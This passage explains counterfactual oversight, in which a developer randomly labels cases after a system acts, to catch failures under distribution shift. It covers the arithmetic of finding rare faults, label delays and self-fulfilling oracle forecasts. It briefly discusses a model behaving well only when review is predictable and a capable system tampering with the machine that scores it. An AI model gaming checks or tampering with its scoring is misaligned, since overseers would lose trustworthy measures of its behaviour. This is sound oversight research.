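A developer who cannot predict the shift can label cases from actual use. Paul Christiano's Arbital essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes labelling a random subset of the cases that a system handles and continuing to train the system on that subset. The developer randomly chooses which cases to label after the system has produced its output. If the system cannot predict the choice, labelled and unlabelled cases have the same distribution, even when the system's own actions brought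 some of those cases about.

In the earlier bounds, the divergence between the labelled cases and the rest is zero, so only sampling error remains. Nobody has to guess which feature is suspect. The guarantee would fail if the choice of cases were predictable. If the lender reviewed decisions only on Mondays, for example, a model could be accurate on Mondays and wrong the rest of the week.

Christiano expects the method to be more than most applications need and doubts that anyone would have to use a cryptographic random number generator to choose cases. He values it as evidence that misleading correlations in training data need not be fatal, even for very capable systems.

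Random labelling is poor at finding rare failures. With 1,000 labelled cases, the probability of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

A system that handles a million cases would produce about 100 such faults, and the developer would probably see none of them. The developer would need about 30,000 labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At five minutes per label, the time needed to revise a film review, the labelling would take 2,500 hours.

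Knowing where a fault is likely to occur reduces the number of labels needed to find it. If the fault occurs only in the 1% of cases where two features disagree, and affects one in 100 of those, then labelling a random 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding it. But these labels provide no evidence about the other 99% of cases, so a developer who has guessed the wrong features could miss a much more common fault.

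### How the labels are produced and when they arrive

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, adds a labelling condition for an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions. In the cases chosen for training, nobody may see the oracle's answer until an independent source has supplied the correct one. This prevents forecasts from confirming themselves in the training data, since a published forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure. The labels then record what happens when nobody acts on the forecast, so the measured error does not cover the effects of publishing it.

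In the comments on the post, Alex Turner objects that a physical machine computes the score, so a capable system might interfere with it. Wei Dai replies by comparing a model that tries to give the right answer with one that tries to obtain a good recorded score. As long as neither has a chance to tamper with the scoring, they behave identically in every training case, so labelling more cases of the same kind cannot distinguish them. He suggests that doing so may require examining how the models work internally.

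Labels can also come too late. Wei Dai warns that a system may perform very badly while it is still adjusting to a shift. If a developer labels one case in 1,000 and a shift makes every output wrong, the first error the developer checks will be, on average, the 1,000th. The label itself may also take a long time to obtain. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and may approve thousands of similar loans in the meantime.

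DAgger also lets an imperfect model make mistakes so that the expert can label the situations that follow. These mistakes do little harm in the racing game, where a kart that falls off the track restarts at its centre. If a single failure would be unacceptable, the developer needs to simulate or create dangerous cases and have them labelled before the model is used.
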